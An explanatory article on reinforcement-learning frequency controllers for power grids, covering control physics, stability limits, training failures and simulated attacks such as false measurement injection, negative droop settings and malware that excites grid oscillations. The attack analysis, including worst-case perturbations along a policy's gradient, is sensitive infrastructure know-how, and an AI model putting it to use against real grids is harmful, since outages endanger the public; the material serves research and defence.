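# Adversarial attacks and defences on learned frequency controllers in power grids

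## How is grid frequency controlled, and what would a learning agent do?

A power grid carries alternating current at a nearly constant frequency, 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. The frequency holds steady only while generation matches demand. Load frequency control (LFC) automatically restores this balance after a disturbance. Conventional LFC applies a short formula whose settings engineers choose in advance. A learned controller instead applies a rule it acquired in training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. Researchers have built many such controllers, nearly all in simulation. Some have also studied how these controllers fail when an attacker feeds them false measurements or corrupts their training, or when they learn the wrong behaviour without any attack.

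### Why an imbalance moves the frequency

In a conventional power station, a turbine drives a heavy rotating generator, and all such generators on one grid turn in step. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC)'s *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) treats each grid as one large machine. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency, which is proportional to their speed, falls. When the turbines supply more than customers draw, the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

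The swing equation puts this into symbols. Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui, in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, write it for one control area, a region whose operator is responsible for its own balance:

M dΔf/dt = ΔPm − ΔPL − ΔPtie − DΔf

- Δf is the deviation of the area's frequency from its planned value, and dΔf/dt is the rate at which that deviation changes.
- ΔPm is the change in the mechanical power that the turbines deliver.
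- ΔPL is the change in load, meaning customers' demand.
- ΔPtie is the change in the net power that the area exports over its tie lines, the lines to neighbouring areas.
- D is the damping coefficient. It measures how far demand itself falls as the frequency falls, mainly because electric motors slow down and draw less power.
- M is the inertia constant, which measures the energy of the rotating machines.

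Engineers usually express these quantities per unit (pu), as fractions of a chosen base. A frequency deviation of 0.01 pu on a 60 Hz grid is 0.6 Hz, and M is then measured in seconds. The equation is an approximation that holds for small deviations from a normal operating point.

Suppose demand jumps by 0.1 pu in an isolated area with M = 10 seconds. In the first instant the turbines have not responded and the frequency has not moved, so every term on the right except ΔPL is zero. The frequency starts to fall at 0.1/10 = 0.01 pu per second, or 0.6 Hz per second. With half the inertia it would fall twice as fast. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from a US national laboratory, explains that inertia is valuable because rotational energy covers the shortfall for a few seconds, while slower mechanical equipment detects the problem and responds.

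### Droop, area control error and protection relays

That response is primary control, and it needs no communication. Each generator has a governor, a device that opens the turbine's valve as the frequency falls and closes it as the frequency rises. The droop, R, sets the strength of the response. It is the fractional change in frequency that would move the generator through its whole output range. A typical droop is 5 per cent, according to NERC, so on a 60 Hz grid a deviation of 3 Hz would move a generator through its whole range. Governors do not respond to very small deviations, within a range called the deadband, and they cannot add power once a generator is at its limit.

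After the governors and turbines have settled, the mechanical power obeys ΔPm = ΔPc − Δf/R, where ΔPc is a change in the generators' setpoint that comes from the next level of control. Take the same load step of 0.1 pu, with D = 1 and R = 0.05, and leave ΔPc at zero. At the new equilibrium the frequency no longer changes, so the swing equation becomes

0 = −Δf/R − ΔPL − DΔf

and therefore

Δf = −ΔPL/(D + 1/R) = −0.1/(1 + 20) = −0.1/21 ≈ −0.0048 pu.

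On a 60 Hz grid that is about −0.29 Hz, so the frequency settles near 59.71 Hz. The governors supply about 0.095 pu of the missing 0.1 pu, and demand falls by the remaining 0.005 pu. D = 1 is realistic, since NERC considers a load response of 1 to 2.5 per cent per hertz reasonable, which corresponds to a D between 0.6 and 1.5. The load step, however, is severe. By NERC's figures, losing 1,000 MW of generation lowers the frequency by about 0.05 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of North America east of the Rockies, and by about 0.15 Hz in the much smaller Texas grid.

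Droop cannot close the remaining gap, because a governor holds its extra output only while the frequency is low. Secondary control, also known as automatic generation control (AGC), gets round this by moving the setpoint itself. It works from the area control error:

ACE = ΔPtie + βΔf

Here β, the frequency bias, converts a frequency deviation into an amount of power. Operators try to set it close to the area's own natural response, which is D + 1/R = 21 in the worked example, so that a shortfall produces a nonzero ACE only in the area where it occurs, which then has to correct it. When demand jumps in a neighbouring area, the governors at home raise their output and the extra power flows out over the tie lines. ΔPtie rises by as much as βΔf falls, so the home area's ACE stays at zero and AGC does not change its setpoints.

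In an example from NERC, an area has arranged to import 300 MW but is importing 310 MW, and the frequency is slightly high at 60.01 Hz. With a bias of 50 MW per 0.1 Hz, the ACE is −10 + 5 = −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is above 60 Hz, because its 10 MW of excess imports is larger than the 5 MW it should cut to help lower the frequency.

The conventional rule for turning ACE into a command, as Masoumi and Korkali (2025), in *Quantum-Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Frequency Regulation Enhancement*, set it out, has a proportional and an integral term:

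u(t) = −KP ACE(t) − KI ∫ACE dt

Engineers choose the gains KP and KI, and the participating generators divide the total command u in agreed shares. A PID controller adds a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error changes. The integral term removes the offset because it keeps changing whenever ACE is not zero, so the loop can settle only when ACE is zero. In the worked example, that happens when ΔPc reaches 0.1 pu. The frequency is then back at 60 Hz, and the governors' own contribution is zero.

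Secondary control acts over one to ten minutes, according to NERC, compared with 10 to 60 seconds for primary control. Control centres typically collect their data every two to six seconds. Tertiary control reschedules power stations over longer periods to restore reserves and to meet demand at the lowest cost. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost Efficient Distributed Load Frequency Control* (Rozada, Apostolopoulou and Alonso, 2020) emphasises the second of these aims.

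Protection relays, the last resort, are automatic switches that disconnect equipment when the frequency leaves a safe band. Denholm and colleagues report that relays begin to cut off customers at 59.5 Hz in most of the United States and at 59.3 Hz in Texas. This is meant to reduce demand to what the remaining generators can supply. In the worked example, the frequency settles only about 0.2 Hz above the 59.5 Hz threshold, and it would dip lower before settling. A controller that pushed it the wrong way would therefore have little margin.

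Generators also have frequency relays, which can deepen a shortfall by disconnecting generators too readily. NERC's *PRC-024-4* limits the relays' settings and takes effect on 1 October 2026, according to Ianni's *Protection System Settings*, a notice from the regional reliability body for Texas. In the Eastern Interconnection, the standard bars frequency relays from tripping a generator between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, apart from documented equipment limits. They may trip at once at or below 57.8 Hz and at or above 61.8 Hz. Between the no-trip band and these thresholds, the generator must stay connected for a minimum time that shrinks as the deviation grows. By the standard's formula, this time is about half an hour at 59.5 Hz and about 33 seconds at 58.5 Hz. The standard allows relays to trip beyond these limits but doesn't require it. A new companion standard, PRC-029-1, sets requirements for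 plants that connect through inverters, the power electronics that link solar panels and batteries to the grid.

### What a reinforcement learning agent does

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to control the grid by trial and error instead of following a fixed formula. At each step, the agent receives an observation (a set of measurements) and returns an action, here a command to change generation. The simulated grid then moves to its next state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. In *LLMs are Few-Shot Decision-Makers* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the reward is minus the square of the frequency deviation, with a further penalty once the deviation passes a permitted maximum. The agent chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the total reward.

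The designer sets the agent's aims through that reward. Rozada and colleagues score operating cost as well as frequency, and they call the reward's design critical because it determines what each agent learns. If the reward left out the tie lines, an agent would have no incentive to keep its power exchange with neighbouring areas on schedule.

A single reward says little about whether a command was a good one, because turbines take seconds to respond. Training methods therefore estimate an action value:

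Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This is the sum of the rewards r the agent receives if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The discount factor γ, slightly below one, gives later rewards less weight. Dini and colleagues set γ to 0.995 in a simulation with steps of 0.1 seconds. If the agent acts at every step, a reward 20 seconds ahead counts for a little over a third of an immediate one, and a reward a minute ahead for about 5 per cent. Such an agent learns to look tens of seconds ahead, whereas conventional secondary control acts over minutes.

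Actor-critic methods train two networks together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates Q. After each batch of experience, the training program first adjusts the critic so that its estimate for the current step is closer to the reward that followed plus γ times its estimate for the next step. It then uses the critic to find which small change in the actor's command would raise Q, and adjusts the actor's parameters to move the command in that direction. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is an actor-critic method for continuous quantities such as a power setpoint. Its actor outputs a specific number instead of choosing from a fixed set of actions.

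A grid with several areas needs several agents. Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) trains them together and lets each act alone afterwards. Dini and colleagues apply it to the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard benchmark network, which in their version has nine generators and three control areas with one agent each. The observation of the agent for one area consists of five numbers:

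- the frequency deviation, Δf
- the deviation in tie-line power, ΔPtie
- the change in the turbines' mechanical power, ΔPm
- the integral of ACE over time
- the rate of change of ACE

The actor uses these inputs to compute one number, the setpoint change ΔPc for the area's generators. A conventional AGC system issues the same command at the same place in the loop but computes it from ACE alone.

The critic has many more inputs. During training it receives the observations and actions of all three agents, 15 measurements and 3 commands in total, because the tie lines couple the areas. The result of a command in one area depends on what the agents in the other two are doing, and those agents keep changing during training. If an agent trained by itself, the same command in the same local conditions would produce different results early and late in training, and the agent's own measurements would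 not explain the difference. The critic can account for this difference because its inputs include the other agents' actions. Dini and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme of independently trained DDPG agents for handling tie-line exchange poorly, although their own simulations do not compare the two schemes.

After 1,000 training episodes, the critics are discarded and only the actors are deployed. Each actor needs only measurements from its own area. Rozada and colleagues, who give every generator its own agent, consider this a main advantage because the controllers need no communication links with one another. However, it also means that a deployed actor has no information from the rest of the grid against which to check its own readings.

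### Issuing commands or tuning a conventional controller

The agents of Dini and colleagues issue commands directly, as do those in many other studies. *Model-Free Load Frequency Control of Nonlinear Power Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) stays close to conventional practice. Its agent controls a single area using the same three quantities as a PID controller, and its actor network is first trained to imitate a tuned PID controller. According to the paper, a randomly initialised actor produces commands outside the normal range and abnormal grid states, which slow training.

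More recent work departs further from the PID controller. Masoumi and Korkali build quantum circuits into the actor and critic of a DDPG agent. In a simulated 14-bus network, the better of their two training methods kept the frequency above 59.9 Hz after a 60 per cent jump in load at one point. Yang and colleagues use a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to control a microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. Their model learns to reproduce the actions in records of expert control, rather than learning by trial and error. In operation, it receives a short stretch of such a record as a prompt, from which it can infer how that particular microgrid behaves. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) also uses imitation learning.

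| Study | What the agent receives | What it commands |
|---|---|---|
| Rozada and colleagues | frequency deviation and the generator's current secondary command | an increase or decrease in that command |
| Chen and colleagues | frequency deviation, its integral and its derivative | generation command for one area |
| Masoumi and Korkali | frequencies of five generators | power setpoints of the generators |
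| Dini and colleagues | five measurements from one area | setpoint change for that area |
| Yang and colleagues | frequency deviation, governor valve position, and the output of generator, storage, solar and wind | separate commands to generator, storage, solar and wind |

A more cautious design keeps the PID controller and lets the agent adjust only its gains. The clearest description comes from the heating and cooling of buildings, where the architecture is the same. In the gain-tuning class that *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) defines, the agent observes how the loop responds and returns new proportional, integral and derivative gains, while the PID controller still computes the error and issues every command. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lets the agent update the gains at every step but adds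 a safeguard that forces them back inside fixed limits. For power grids, Dini and colleagues cite a 2025 design by Muduli, Jena and Moger that applies an adaptive PID controller of this kind to AGC across several areas. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) covers a hybrid that builds the PID structure into the policy network.

When an agent tunes the gains of a PID controller, the familiar PID formula still computes the generator commands from the measurements, so the commands are easier to predict and limit. But limits help only if the gains they allow suit the grid. A false measurement can also affect the generators both through the PID formula and through the gains the agent chooses in response.

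### Why researchers want learned control

The usual complaint about conventional AGC is that its gains stay fixed while the grid changes, which Masoumi and Korkali argue makes it less accurate. Engineers can design more elaborate controllers, but many of those need an accurate model of the grid, and Chen and colleagues point out that renewable generation makes such a model harder to obtain. Real generators also have deadbands and limits on how fast their output can change, which the simple linear equations leave out. Microgrids are even harder to model. Yang and colleagues note that their inertia and damping are hard to estimate, and that how much a battery can contribute depends on its state of health. They designed their model to learn from records of expert control because, they say, microgrid operators can usually obtain such records but not reliable parameters.

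Frequency control is becoming more urgent because grids are losing inertia. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries that connect through inverters do not inherently supply it, and they are displacing the rotating generators that do. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's transmission operators, is studying how much inertia Continental Europe will need to survive a split of its grid into separate parts. Great Britain's minimum was 120 gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s), a measure of the energy in all rotating machines, when the regulator, Ofgem, issued its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026). The system operator, NESO, had proposed lowering it to 102 GVA·s. By the swing equation, a sudden loss of 1 GW of supply would initially make Britain's frequency fall at about 0.21 Hz per second with 120 GVA·s of inertia and about 0.25 Hz per second with 102 GVA·s.

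A grid with less inertia does not necessarily need a learned controller. NESO judged that the lower minimum would not materially raise the risk, and recommended buying another 200 MW of a fast frequency-response service to reduce the remaining risk. Denholm and colleagues note that inverters can react many times faster than mechanical governors, so the equipment that removes inertia can also reduce the need for it. Inertia shapes the first seconds after a disturbance, before the secondary loop of a large grid has done much. An agent that had to wait two to six seconds for each set of data could do little in that time. Low inertia is therefore a stronger reason to use a learned controller in microgrids, where the margins are narrow and an agent like that of Yang and colleagues controls batteries and inverters directly.

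## How can a wrong controller destabilise a grid?

A controller can destabilise a grid by pushing the frequency further from its planned value, or by pushing it back so hard that it overshoots. The physics is the same whether an attacker altered the controller or its training went wrong.

### A response with the wrong sign

Take an isolated area that is in balance, with a controller that changes generation by −kΔf. The constant k is the strength of the response. For a governor with droop R it equals 1/R, so a 5 per cent droop gives k = 20. If turbines responded instantly, the swing equation would become

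M dΔf/dt = −(D + k)Δf

and its solution would be

Δf(t) = Δf(0) e^(−(D + k)t/M).

When D + k is positive, any deviation dies away. With M = 10 seconds, D = 1 and k = 20, it shrinks by almost two-thirds in half a second. If the response has the wrong sign, the controller cuts generation when the frequency is low. With k = −2, for example, D + k = −1 and the deviation grows as e^(t/10), doubling every 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9 seconds. An ordinary deviation of 0.05 Hz then reaches 0.5 Hz after about 23 seconds, the threshold at which most US relays begin to cut off customers on a 60 Hz grid.

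Here k is the combined response of every generator in the area, so one faulty controller among many may do little. If each generator has a 5 per cent droop and a share s of the capacity responds backwards, the total is D + 20(1 − 2s), which turns negative only when s exceeds 52.5 per cent. Smaller shares still do harm. With half the capacity reversed, the governors cancel one another and only the damping D = 1 remains. The area is still mathematically stable, but a load step of 0.1 pu would lower the frequency by 6 Hz (0.1 pu) instead of 0.29 Hz, and relays would act long before it fell that far.

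Governors offer less protection against a reversed secondary loop, because the loop's integral term accumulates error. In an isolated area with β = D + 1/R, the ACE equals the gap between the setpoint change ΔPc and the load change ΔPL once the governors have settled. An integral controller with gain KI closes that gap at a rate of KI per second. Reversing the sign of KI makes the gap widen at the same rate, however small KI is. After the earlier load step of 0.1 pu, the governors hold the frequency at 59.71 Hz. With a reversed gain of 0.01 per second, it would then drift down to 59.5 Hz in a little under a minute. The agents of Rozada and colleagues raise or lower a standing command at each step, so a persistent error in their output would accumulate in the same way.

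### A response that is too strong

Equipment takes time to respond because the governor has to move the valve and the turbine then has to build up power. If the response is strong, the extra power may still be arriving after the frequency has recovered, which pushes the frequency past its planned value. The controller then reverses its correction, but this also takes effect late, and each swing can be larger than the one before.

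The limit on k follows from a short calculation. Let the governor have a lag of 0.2 seconds and the turbine a lag of 0.5 seconds, and look for deviations that vary as e^(st). A solution s with a negative real part describes a deviation that dies away, and one with a positive real part describes a deviation that grows. In this notation, each lag of T seconds divides the controller's response by 1 + Ts, so the swing equation gives

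Ms + D + k/[(1 + 0.2s)(1 + 0.5s)] = 0.

With M = 10 and D = 1, multiplying out gives

(10s + 1)(0.1s² + 0.7s + 1) + k = 0

s³ + 7.1s² + 10.7s + (1 + k) = 0.

The Routh test settles the question without solving the cubic. For s³ + as² + bs + c = 0, every solution has a negative real part exactly when a, b and c are positive and ab is greater than c. Here that means

7.1 × 10.7 = 75.97 > 1 + k, so k < 74.97.

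The response k must therefore stay below about 75, which corresponds to a droop of 1.3 per cent. A conventional 5 per cent droop, at k = 20, is well below this limit. Because c must be positive, k must also be greater than −1, which is the wrong-sign limit from before.

At the upper limit, the frequency oscillates at √10.7 ≈ 3.3 radians per second, or one cycle every 1.9 seconds. A control centre that collects data every two to six seconds could not follow or damp an oscillation that fast. Measurement and communication delays add further lag, which lowers the limit.

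A droop controller has one value of k, which an engineer can check in advance. A neural network's effective k is the slope of its output against the frequency deviation, which generally varies with the size of the deviation or with the other measurements the network receives. The slope can be safe near 60 Hz but be too steep, or have the wrong sign, half a hertz away.

### From frequency deviation to outage

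The two kinds of instability tend to set off different relays. Some generators have relays that respond to the frequency's rate of change as well as relays that respond to the frequency itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chain Attacks Against Frequency and Voltage Control* (Mohamed, Lee and Kundur, 2023), a study of simulated attacks, uses trip limits of 57.4 and 61.7 Hz for the frequency and gives 0.5 to 3 Hz per second as the typical range of limits for the rate of change. The wrong-sign example drifts slowly, changing by only 0.05 Hz per second when its deviation is 0.5 Hz, so it reaches the frequency limit first. In the oscillating example, a swing of 0.31 Hz to either side already produces a peak rate of 1 Hz per second. A relay set to that rate could disconnect a generator while the frequency was still well above 59.5 Hz.

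Losing a generator creates a new shortfall, and it also removes that generator's inertia and governor response. Suppose that the worked example's area, with M = 10 seconds and a combined governor response of 20, loses a tenth of its generation. Inertia falls to 9 seconds and the governor response to 18, so the frequency settles at

Δf = −0.1/(1 + 18) ≈ −0.0053 pu,

or about 59.68 Hz. If a second loss of the same size follows, the area is short by 0.2 pu with a governor response of only 16. The frequency would then settle near 59.29 Hz, and relays would start to disconnect customers on the way down. The second loss more than doubles the deviation, and it also starts a faster fall, 0.75 Hz per second compared with 0.67 for the first.

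Cutting off customers reduces the shortfall but does not correct the controller. If the controller's response is reversed, any remaining frequency deviation will start to grow again. If the relays disconnect too much load and the frequency rises above 60 Hz, the controller will add generation and push it higher.

The disturbance spreads to neighbouring areas through the tie lines. Mohamed and colleagues simulated a supply-chain attack on a standard test system with two areas of two generators each. They assumed that malware was in one generator's governor before installation or arrived in an update. The malware was a trained agent that had only local measurements and acted every 0.2 seconds. It learned to excite the system's natural, weakly damped oscillation, and they found that the swings grew faster in the other area than in the one under attack. In their stronger case, frequency changed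 by more than 1 Hz per second in both areas, and they expected generators to trip in less than 15 seconds.

The study switched tripping off so that the simulation could continue, so the trips are a prediction and the simulation does not show a cascade. The study also used this test system because its oscillations are poorly damped, which makes it an easy target. It did not test any defences.

### Why microgrids have less margin

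The same sequence of events happens faster in a low-inertia microgrid. The test microgrid in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* has two diesel generators of 2 MW, each with an inertia constant H of 1 second. Since M = 2H, M is 2 seconds. A load step of 0.1 pu would initially make the frequency fall at 3 Hz per second, compared with 0.6 Hz per second when M is 10 seconds. With k = −2 and D = 1, a deviation would double every 1.4 seconds instead of every 7 seconds.

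The upper limit on response strength is also lower. With M = 2 and the same lags of 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, the Routh test gives k < 19, so an ordinary 5 per cent droop would be unstable. Diesel engines respond faster than large turbines, which restores some of the stability margin. With this microgrid's lags of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, and D still at 1, the limit is about 35, less than half the figure for the larger system.

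A microgrid also has fewer machines to counteract a faulty one. With two equal generators, a single reversed controller accounts for half of the governor response. The starting margin is also small. Without support from its wind turbines, the simulated microgrid dips to about 59.35 Hz after a sudden imbalance of 0.75 MW, below its 59.5 Hz safety limit. Load-shedding relays act only after a set delay, so a brief dip like this typically does not trigger them, but the delay would not help against a deviation that keeps growing.

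### What happens when an attacker alters droop settings?

An inverter's droop is a software setting that operators may be able to change remotely. Two simulation studies examined what an attacker could do with that ability. In both, the attacker is a learning agent and the controllers it attacks are conventional.

*Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, Hassanaly and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the New England test system reduced to 10 buses, or connection points, each with an inverter. The attacker can see the grid's full state and alter the droop of any inverter, but only one at a time. Negative droop did the most damage, as the wrong-sign calculation would suggest. That calculation treats the area as one machine, so it cannot show the study's other main finding, that the effect depends heavily on which bus the attacker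 chooses. One of the agents also exploited a flaw in the simulator, so an attacking agent's high score does not by itself show a weakness in the grid.

These assumptions favour the attacker, since a real intruder would rarely have a full and instant view of the grid. The runs also last only five seconds, too short for secondary control to respond or operators to intervene. Prasad and colleagues did not test any defences.

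A follow-up study, *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection* (Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly, 2024), shares one author with the first and uses the same 10-bus system. It trained an attacker and a detector against each other. A neural network predicts the grid's next state from its recent ones, and the detector uses the prediction error to decide which inverter, if any, has an altered droop. Over five training runs, the detector was right 63 to 77 per cent of the time. A detector trained beforehand on a fixed set of artificial attacks was right 36 to 61 per cent of the time against the same attackers.

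The jointly trained detector lost its advantage against simpler attacks. When the attacker held one inverter at the most damaging setting throughout, the detector trained in advance did better at every bus except one, which had been a frequent target during joint training. Chen and colleagues then combined the two methods by starting joint training from the detector trained in advance. The combined detector matched or beat that detector on the constant attacks. Against the new attackers trained alongside it, its accuracy was only 33 to 46 per cent, compared with 12 to 33 per cent for the detector trained in advance. Those attackers were harder to detect, but they caused less than half as much frequency deviation on average. The detector only identifies the affected inverter and does not restore its droop.

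The second study, *Destabilizing attack and robust defense for inverter-based microgrids* (Wang and Pal, 2023), concerns small-signal stability, which means that small deviations die away. The Routh test checks for the same property. The attacker changes the droop gains of a microgrid's inverters. Operators can adjust these gains so that the inverters help regulate the grid. The analysis links such changes to a loss of stability, and a learning agent then searches for the sequence of changes that would destabilise the system with the least effort. Wang and Pal also train a defence strategy that takes the attacker into account. They tested the attack and the defence on a microgrid with 4 inverters and on a 123-bus network with 10.

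The droop studies matter for learned controllers mainly because some agents are designed to have the same power to change a conventional controller's gains. Such an agent can choose a destabilising value by itself unless fixed limits prevent it.

### Failures without an attacker

Such a mistake can come from the reward, which can accidentally omit instability because training runs are often short. In the wrong-sign example, a deviation that doubles every 7 seconds grows by only 22 per cent in 2 seconds. If training runs lasted 2 seconds, that controller would earn almost the same reward as one that merely responded weakly.

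Cui and Zhang (2021) documented a failure of this general kind in *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability*. They trained neural networks to control inverters on the 10-generator New England system, using only the frequency at each inverter's own location. The training runs lasted 2 seconds and started from random disturbances, and the score combined the largest frequency deviation with the control effort. The trained controller scored about 14 per cent better than a conventional droop controller with optimised settings.

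They then simulated a longer run in which the system began away from equilibrium and lost two transmission lines at 6 seconds. The learned controller diverged, while the droop controller kept the system stable. In another test, one generator lost half its capacity at 4 seconds, and the frequencies under the learned controller were still oscillating when the simulation ended. A second learned controller, whose training also penalised actions that threatened stability, passed both tests. It scored about 19 per cent better than the droop controller and returned the system to a steady state within 2 seconds of losing the lines.

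The line-loss test used a longer run than training did and removed lines that had always been present in training, so its result does not show whether the cause was a gap in the reward or the unfamiliar conditions. A reversed sign is an unlikely explanation, because Cui and Zhang build their controllers so that the response always opposes the deviation.

Average scores can conceal such failures. On a larger 300-bus system, the learned controller without the stability penalty had a median cost about 10 per cent below that of droop, even though some of its runs diverged. An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020), likewise found that a controller's training score had converged normally although it was unstable in use, and pointed out that training can check only a finite number of cases. The problem also occurs without neural networks or trial-and-error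 learning. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, a simple linear controller trained to copy expert actions without a stability constraint kept the first frequency dip within the permitted limit and then diverged.

A learned controller can work in conditions it was not trained on. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026), a learned controller stabilised the grid after a fault excluded from its training, while a decentralised controller used for comparison failed in every trial. The range of the training data is also not a reliable guide to where a controller will work. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) describes a controller trained at 0.85 to 1.15 times the normal load of a simulated 140-bus network. A safety layer had to override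 it in about 1 per cent of cases at normal load and above, including at 1.2 times normal, which was outside the training range. The override rate rose sharply at 0.8 to 0.9 times normal, although part of that range was in the training data. A conventional PID controller took over in those cases, and the frequency stayed at 60 Hz.

The simulator may also be wrong. To study this, *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* (2026) sets up two versions of a 68-bus network, one for the operator's model and one for the actual grid. In its example, inertia is 1.2 pu in the model and 0.7 pu on the grid, damping is 0.15 in the model and 0.05 on the grid, and inverter droop is 1 per cent in the model and 2.1 per cent on the grid. After the same imbalance, the actual frequency would start to fall about 1.7 times as fast as the model predicts, and the inverters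 would provide less than half the predicted support for a given deviation.

These gaps were chosen for the experiment, not measured on a real grid, but a gap of this size could make a good controller dangerous. If M in the Routh calculation falls in the same proportion, from 10 to 5.8 seconds, the limit on k drops from 75 to about 46. A controller that had learned a response of k = 60 would then be stable in every simulation on the operator's model, but its oscillations would grow on the actual grid.

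## How do false measurements mislead a learned controller?

A controller that works as designed can still issue a harmful command if its measurements are false. In a false data injection attack, the attacker changes the measurements that reach the controller, but not the controller itself. The damage depends on which measurements the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, and how large a change can go undetected.

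### What attackers are assumed to be able to do

A survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorts attacks on learning agents by whether they target the agent's observations, actions, rewards or model. For frequency control, Mohamed and Kundur (2023), in *On the Use of Reinforcement Learning*, consider four channels: the frequency reading sent to the control centre, the tie-line reading, the generation command and the load. A false reading makes the controller compute the wrong command, whereas a false command bypasses the controller, so it makes little difference whether that controller was learned. An attacker who switches load on and off disturbs the grid but leaves the readings accurate. Most work on learned controllers concerns false readings. Dini and colleagues consider the measurement path more exposed than the command path because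 operators are less likely to encrypt it.

A white-box attacker knows the parameters of the controller's network; a black-box attacker does not, and studies differ widely in what they let that attacker know or do instead. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker submit observations to the agent and see its commands. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (Wan, Zeng and Sun, 2022) also tests an attacker who prepares false data on one agent and uses them against another. *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control* (Shereen, Kazari and Dán) distinguishes a "strong" attacker, who knows which controller the operator uses, from a "weak" one, who does not. Even the weak attacker knows the microgrid's layout, line parameters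 and droop settings.

In Mohamed and Kundur's study, the attacker is a learning agent that starts with no knowledge of the grid and observes only the frequency and its rate of change. The agent practised on a simplified simulation of the target microgrid, so whoever trains one needs at least a rough model. However, Mohamed and Kundur found that one trained agent could succeed against microgrids with different parameters.

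The perturbation bound ε limits the size of the false change, because control centres reject implausible data. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) gives the two usual forms. An ℓ2 bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each measurement separately. Either bound is hard to interpret without its units. On a 60 Hz grid, a false frequency change of 0.02 pu is 1.2 Hz, more than twice the deviation at which most US relays begin to cut off customers, whereas a change of 0.02 Hz is smaller than the dip that follows the loss of one large power station.

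| Study | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | Limit on the change | Controller under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and Kundur | a reading, the command or the load | grid frequency | up to 3.5 Hz for false frequency readings in the detailed simulations | conventional LFC in a microgrid |
| Shereen and colleagues | voltage and frequency readings of some generators | the microgrid's parameters and, if "strong", the controller | a fixed limit per reading | learned voltage control with conventional frequency control |
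| Chen, Arnold and colleagues | the agent's measurements | the agent's answers to queries | 5 per cent on a normalised scale | learned voltage and topology control |
| Wan and colleagues | voltage and load readings | the agent's parameters, or those of a different agent | a fixed distance from the true readings | learned emergency load shedding |
| Dini and colleagues | frequency and tie-line readings | nothing, since the errors are random | standard deviation of 0.02 | learned LFC |

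### How far a small error can move a command

Let o be the true observation, μ(o) the command that the policy computes from it, and δ the false change. For a small δ, Dini and colleagues approximate the change in the command by

Δa = μ(o + δ) − μ(o) ≈ J δ.

When the agent issues one command, the policy's gradient with respect to its observation, J, is a list of slopes, one for each measurement. Each slope is the change in the command per unit change in that measurement. If an attacker adds a small error δ to the measurements, the command changes by about Jδ, which equals the length of J times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The change is largest in size when δ points along J or directly against it, so an attacker with an ℓ2 bound of ε on δ can move the command by at most about ε‖J‖, where ‖J‖ is the length of J.

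Take a policy with two readings, a = tanh(3x − 4y). The tanh function keeps the command between −1 and 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero, so near x = y = 0 the gradient is J = (3, −4), with length √(9 + 16) = 5. A perturbation of length 0.02 can then move the command by

0.02 × 5 = 0.10.

The attacker gets this result by raising x by 0.012 and lowering y by 0.016. Raising x by 0.016 and y by 0.012 is an equally large change but has no effect, because 3 × 0.016 − 4 × 0.012 = 0. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction moves the command by 0.10 × 2/π ≈ 0.064 on average, so a test with random errors would understate the worst case by more than a third.

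The response strength k in the wrong-sign and oscillation examples is one of the slopes in J, apart from its sign. A policy with zero gradient everywhere could not be misled, but it would also never respond to the grid. Conventional controllers also have a gradient, made up of their gains. Dini and colleagues warn that a deep network's gradient can be very large, though they do not report its size for their own agents.

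The gradient also changes with the operating point, so a policy that is hard to mislead in one state may be much easier to mislead in another. If 3x − 4y = 2, the command is already at 96 per cent of its limit, the slope of tanh is only about 0.07, and the same worst-case perturbation moves the command by about 0.007.

The gap between random and worst-case errors widens as the number of inputs grows. A random error raises the command through some inputs and lowers it through others, so the effects largely cancel. An attacker chooses the changes so that they all push the command in the same direction. For errors of the same total length, the worst case changes the command 1.6 times as much as the random average with two inputs, 2.7 times as much with five, and about 12.5 times as much with 100. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a related result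 for networks that sort inputs into categories. With d inputs, a random perturbation has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case one to change the category, provided the boundary between categories is not too curved.

This explains why the best-known examples come from images, which have thousands of pixels. The agent of Dini and colleagues has five inputs, so small changes can add up much less, and how steeply its output changes with each input matters more.

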